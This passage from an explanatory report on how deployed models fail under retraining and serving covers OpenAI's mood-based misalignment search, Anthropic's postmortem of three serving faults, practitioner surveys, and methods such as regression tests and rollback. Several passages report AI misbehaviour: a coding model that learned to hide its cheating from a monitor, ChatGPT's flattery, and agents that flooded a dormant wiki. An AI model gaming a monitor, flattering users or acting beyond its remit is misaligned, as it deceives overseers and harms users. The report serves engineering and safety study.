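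Engineers must also decide what to count. The Composer team was already tracking edits, and OpenAI counted goblins only because one researcher had asked. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search that does not require engineers to know the fault in advance. OpenAI used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT had ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, which would have seemed normal in a single reply.

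The method also recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone, and newer judging models were more accurate than older ones. But flattery often improves a user's mood, at least for a while, so a search that starts from worsening moods could miss many conversations like those that followed the April 2025 update. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI does not use mood as a training target. Training on mood could make it unreliable as a warning sign, just as rewarding a coding model for passing its monitor taught the model to hide its cheating.

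### What the companies' reports leave out

The reports cannot show how often continued training fails. Cursor could release more than 1,700 versions of Composer a year at its fastest pace, but it does not say how many it has released or how many had faults. It chose two errors as examples. None of the three reports mentions catastrophic forgetting or an unstable loss. Release tests may catch these problems before users see them, or the companies may have had no reason to write about them.

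The causes are also uncertain. The GPT-4o rollback removed every change in the update at once, so we can't tell from the improvement which change mattered most. OpenAI wrote that each "may have played a part". It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes and test each one for sycophancy.

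Outside reporting can fill some gaps. From the *New York Times* interviews, the public learned more about how much daily return visits mattered in choosing HH, and about the faults in the version that replaced it. This reporting also has limits, because some of the employees spoke anonymously and others spoke with the company's approval.

Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. In September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. There is no sign that continued training caused the episode, but it shows that a company can know of a serious incident without telling the public.

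Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour and included six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered the process the same day. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, so the number of reports does not measure how often its models misbehave.

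## Engineers' accounts, outage counts and release checks

Companies publish reports on only a few striking incidents. Engineers who run models every day see many smaller faults, and their papers, interviews and outage records cover a wider range of failures.

### Early warnings from Google

The best-known account, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), draws on experience with live systems at Google to explain why models are harder to maintain than to build. It reports no experiments or counts, but later researchers tested several of its warnings.

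*Entanglement* means that changing one part of a system alters the effect of all the others. Sculley and colleagues summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they apply it to inputs, learning settings and the choice of data. Suppose three classifiers vote on 100 tickets and each gets a different ten wrong, so the majority is always right. Engineers then reduce the first classifier's mistakes to five, but all five are on tickets that the second also gets wrong. The first classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, while the majority's falls from 100% to 95%. *Fixes That Fail* later confirmed by experiment that a better component can make a whole system worse.

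A *correction cascade* begins when engineers adapt an existing model to a slightly different problem by training a small correction on top of it. For example, a model overestimates the handling time of German tickets by three minutes, so a second model subtracts three. When somebody fixes the first model, the second still subtracts three minutes, and the estimates become too low. Once several corrections are stacked, any improvement can do harm, and the team may stop improving anything. Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the original model the inputs it needs to tell the cases apart, or building a separate model. *Fixes That Fail* tested a related but harder case, in which the harm remained after engineers had retrained the downstream model.

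An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. The imaginary support company would have one if its staffing team read the classifier's scores from a log file and told nobody. Access restrictions would force such users to identify themselves. Experiments on connected models can measure the resulting damage but not how common undeclared consumers are, because the researchers set up every connection themselves.

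Sculley and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later train on. They suggest adding some randomness to the model's choices or shielding part of the data from its influence. The video-platform experiment that reserved places for new videos supports adding randomness. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, if one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, a change to either system affects clicks on both products and reviews. The trading models of two rival investment companies could form such a loop without either company knowing. The warning about hidden loops has been tested less, since the main experiments on feedback each followed a single system.

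### What practitioners report

Data problems can take years to surface. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who applied AI in fields such as health, farming and road safety. They use the term *data cascade* for a data problem that causes a growing series of harms later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

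The most common trigger, which 54.7% reported, was a physical world messier than the training data. For instance, a model stopped detecting traffic violations after wind and rain moved the cameras slightly. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years. A company that retrains weekly would make more than 100 updates in that time. Other triggers were too little knowledge of the subject (43.4%), conflicting incentives among partners (32.1%) and poor documentation (20.8%).

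One team predicted where poachers would strike, but wildlife patrollers disputed the locations. The data was missing most poaching attacks, so following the predictions could have concentrated patrols in the wrong places, much as in the urn model of policing.

The 92% figure can't be read as a failure rate for AI projects, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, asked specifically about data, and relied on participants' own accounts. Many of the cascades also began when a team first collected its data, before any continued training.

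Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. Seven thought frequent retraining took care of slow, natural changes in the data. Sudden corruption worried them more, and six described missing, incomplete or garbled records that sharply reduced a model's performance. Four mentioned accidentally reversed labels. One recalled a case that a colleague noticed only by reading the code, and thought no test would have found it because accuracy would have dropped only slightly. These counts include only engineers who raised a subject in an open conversation, so the true shares may be higher.

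*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, a later version of the study, reports that running a model needs more human work than building one, although the researchers had expected it to need less.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and 70% had met problems in live systems. The most common problems were declining or incorrect outputs. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring at all.

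Even a team that measures quality may not know how to act on the results. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. A low score could come from the instructions, the document search, the settings or the model. One practitioner asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if its scores were bad, and nobody answered. A release test is of little use unless the team decides beforehand which results will stop a release.

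Most of these people do not train the models they use, and some teams avoid training because of other companies' updates. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 deployed or trial agent systems in depth, 14 of which used models without further training. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work, which they must repeat when the underlying model changes. One team kept older models running because newer ones could break its agent. This is cross-system interference between companies, since the customer's agent depends on the provider's model. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on live trials, user feedback and monitoring.

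### Google's outage count

Outage records are less selective than interviews, which depend on what engineers remember. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) classified 96 outages of one of Google's largest and oldest *pipelines*, the chains of programs that prepare data, train models and deliver them for use. Sixty of the outages had causes that did not directly involve machine learning, such as errors in scheduling programs or in programs that combined data from different sources.

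In slides on the same study, *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021), Google engineer McGlohon attributes 30% of the outages to machine learning itself and 40% to the difficulties of spreading work over many computers. The other count leaves a larger share for machine learning, 36 of 96 outages, so the two summaries probably classify the outages differently. McGlohon lists badly tested releases, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems as typical causes.

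These figures classify outages by cause, which can differ in kind from the effect. For example, an ordinary software fault can match customers with the wrong tickets, and a model trained on that output then learns from distorted data. The count also covers only one pipeline at one company, and a slow decline in quality may never qualify as an outage. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) warns that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are first noticed in public.

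When a model suddenly gets worse, the count still gives engineers good reason to check the surrounding software before blaming the training. Underwood's *SRE for ML* (2021) makes the same point about established models, whose quality problems often come from a shortage of computing resources, a stalled pipeline or wrong serving settings.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three faults in the software that serves the models.

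The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made this far more common, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to go to the same servers as their first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

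The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions.

The third had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. They added a workaround, which also hid a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. In late August they rewrote the code to remove the cause of the original problem and took the workaround out, which exposed the deeper fault. Whether that fault appeared depended on how many requests were handled together and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

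Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks and releases them first to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

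### Telling a serving fault from a training failure

Symptoms alone are a poor guide to whether training or serving caused a failure. A serving fault at Anthropic produced stray foreign characters, but Harmon and colleagues saw random text in several languages from a model that further training had damaged.

A better method is to test old and new weights on two servers. One is the live server, and the other is a *reference server*, which runs the model by a slow, simple method that engineers trust. With invented accuracies, the results might be:

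| Weights and server | Training failure | Serving fault | Fault that only the new weights trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, reference server | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New weights, reference server | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| Old weights, live server | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| New weights, live server | 84% | 84% | 84% |

An engineer who compared only the old and new releases might see a fall from 90% to 84% in all three cases, because a serving fault can begin on the same day that new weights are released. The test has to use realistic traffic, since a fault like Anthropic's third one may not appear when the server handles a single request.

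The pattern of complaints across platforms also helps distinguish misrouting from damaged weights, which would have affected every platform that served them. At their peaks, misrouted requests made up 16% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

If the support company mistakes a serving fault for a training failure and fine-tunes its assistant on that week's conversations, it trains the assistant on the faulty replies and can make the problem worse. Before fine-tuning, engineers should set aside all records from the affected period.

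### Fixed tests and results by subgroup

A *regression test* is a saved set of cases with known answers that engineers run on every new version. It is the most direct check for catastrophic forgetting, provided the set covers the ability that might be lost. It can also detect cross-system interference if engineers run the downstream models as well as the one they changed. It will miss failures on cases that nobody thought to include, and distorted data if the saved answers come from the same faulty source as the training data.

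Test sets therefore need to grow. Ten of the 18 engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described adding failures from live use to their test sets. On one team, three people reviewed a queue of failed predictions every week, and analysts then collected similar cases. But scores from a changing test set can't be compared over time, so a team also needs to keep a fixed set of core cases.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single saved answer is a poor standard for comparison. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of a model's answers to each type of question. Engineers can then measure how far a new version's distribution is from that of the previous version or the first one. Comparing with the first version is better for detecting a slow runaway update, such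 as the spread of goblin mentions in ChatGPT's answers.

Separate results for each subgroup can reveal losses that barely affect the average, such as the support classifier's lost ability to recognize data-deletion requests. They can also reveal distorted data that affects one group, or an upstream change that harms only some users. In trials with several versions of a language model, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that tests aimed at particular risks revealed losses that did not show in overall scores. That evidence is exploratory, but it agrees with Srivastava and colleagues' film-review experiment, in which overall accuracy rose but accuracy on comedies fell.

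Someone has to define the groups, and users often reveal the important ones only after release. One engineer sorted cases by the size of the model's error and built a test set for each weak area. This method can uncover groups that nobody had named.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the old classifier routes 90% of tickets correctly and the new one 88%. If each version handles different tickets, the number each one needs is approximately

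n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two accuracies. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Here n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056)/0.0004, or about 3,840 tickets for each version.

Running both versions on the same saved tickets takes fewer, because only the tickets whose results change matter:

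n = 7.85 × (share lost + share gained) / (share lost − share gained)²

| Comparison | Tickets needed |
|---|---|
| Different tickets for each version | 3,840 per version |
| Same tickets, with 5% lost and 3% gained | 1,570 |
| Same tickets, with 2% lost and none gained | 390 |

A saved test of 200 tickets, which many teams would consider respectable, is too small in all three cases.

The company receives 2,000 tickets a week. If it splits them equally between the versions, the live comparison takes almost four weeks, and three more Sunday updates come due in that time. If only 1% of tickets go to the new version, that version needs about 2,090 tickets and gets 20 a week, so the test takes about two years. Either test takes longer if a few customers send many similar tickets, because those add less information than tickets from different customers.

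Drops in small groups are even harder to detect. With five deletion requests a week, a live test would need about 30 years to detect a two-point drop in that queue. But forgetting often causes a much larger drop, and if the classifier has lost the category completely, ten saved requests are enough to reveal it.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Anthropic's tests missed the misrouted requests. If a wrong server lowered the success rate from 90% to 60% and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would fall by only 0.24 points, and a live comparison would need about 250,000 cases on each side to detect the drop. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests affected, the rate would fall by 4.8 points and about 740 cases on each side would be enough.

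### Trying a new version on live traffic

Many companies release a model in stages. In *shadow mode*, the new version receives live requests but users see only the old version's answers. Engineers can compare the two versions, which helps them catch serving faults, forgetting and inputs that differ from the test data. Shadow mode cannot reveal a feedback loop, because users don't see the new version's answers and so can't react to them.

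Next, a small share of users gets the new version. Ten of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described releasing in several stages. One credited this approach with a chatbot's successful launch, because the team found odd replies while few customers could see them and added rules to filter them out. Another engineer's company took more than three months to try out a single idea.

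Releasing a model to a few users first can catch sudden harm of any kind, including interference with downstream systems that the offline tests left out. It is a weak check for runaway updates because a model that serves 1% of users produces only about 1% of the next round's training data, so the feedback loop hardly starts until everyone has the new version. The results also depend on the choice of measurement. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update looked good because it measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

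To detect slower changes, a company can keep a group of users on an old model for months. If results get worse only for users of the retrained model, training is the likely cause. If they get worse in both groups, engineers should look for changes in the world, the data or the shared software. This comparison is the most useful live check for runaway updates, and it can also reveal gradual forgetting.

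The two groups have to be kept separate. At the support desk, a ticket that the new classifier misroutes may take up staff time that the other group's tickets needed, so both groups suffer and the difference between them shrinks. Su and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by dividing the videos as well as the users. Their experiment is good evidence for the design, although it compared two ways of recommending and did not hold back an old model. Members of a held-back group also miss out on any real improvements.

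### Versioned inputs and drift alarms

If a model depends on another model's output, its owners can keep using a frozen copy of the old output until they have tested the new version. Sculley and colleagues recommend this practice, called versioning, for inputs that change without warning. It would have protected the company's staffing model when the classifier became more confident. Versioning mainly prevents cross-system interference, and the records it creates help engineers trace distorted data to its source. But the frozen copy goes out of date, and running several versions costs money. The evidence for versioning comes from engineering experience and from experiments showing that upstream changes do harm, though those experiments did not measure how many failures versioning prevents.

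*Drift alarms* compare current data with past data and alert an engineer when they differ. Simple checks on missing values, impossible numbers and the proportion of each label are good at catching distorted data. The share of tickets labelled "general question" would have jumped when the support staff closed hundreds of tickets under that label. An alarm will miss errors that leave the proportions unchanged, such as a swap of equal numbers of labels between two queues.

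Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing the labels a model predicts with the labels people later record, and call this test surprisingly useful. It works badly in a feedback loop like the one with the support desk's invoice tickets, where the recorded labels come to match the predictions.

False alarms are the usual complaint about monitoring. If a company watches 100 measurements and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, there is a 63% chance of at least one that day. An engineer in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and other engineers silenced their alerts. Participants in Naveed and colleagues' survey also complained of alert fatigue and said thresholds were hard to set. Tracking accuracy directly would be better, but one engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to learn whether predictions had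 been right.

### Rollback

Rollback limits the harm from any of the four failures, but only after somebody has noticed it. Six of the 18 engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described replacing a faulty model with an older, simpler or retrained one. Anthropic ended two of its three faults by undoing recent changes to its serving software, and ended the third, misrouted requests, by correcting the routing code.

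A rollback succeeds only if the older version is sound and still works with the rest of the system. OpenAI's first rollback of GPT-4o restored a version that was already too flattering. A downstream model retrained on the newer outputs may fail when the old ones return, so a rollback can itself cause interference. Engineers can reduce this risk by saving the weights, serving software, settings and all input versions together, and by practising the return to an earlier set.

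Rollback also leaves the newer training data in place. If the support company restores last month's classifier but keeps the labels the newer one produced, Sunday's training may bring the fault back. The company has to remove or correct those labels before it resumes training.
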